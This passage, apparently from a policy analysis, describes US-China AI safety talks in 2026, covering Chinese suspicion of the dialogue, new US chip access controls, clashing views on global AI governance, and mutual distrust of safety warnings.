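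The Chinese side fears that safety talks are another way to hold China back. Before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow, according to Asia Times (2026). Controls did tighten on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about the agreement that same day, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

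The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry calls it a path toward global governance of AI, with the United Nations at the center. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". An incident channel can work despite that disagreement because it involves only two governments and a narrow subject. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

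Each side also suspects that the other would use a safety warning to slow it down. Yuyuan Tantian has voiced suspicions about the talks, and Trump expressed a similar one in September when he said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". If Beijing told him its testers had found a dangerous ability in the next generation of models, he might well take it as an attempt to get American developers to pause.
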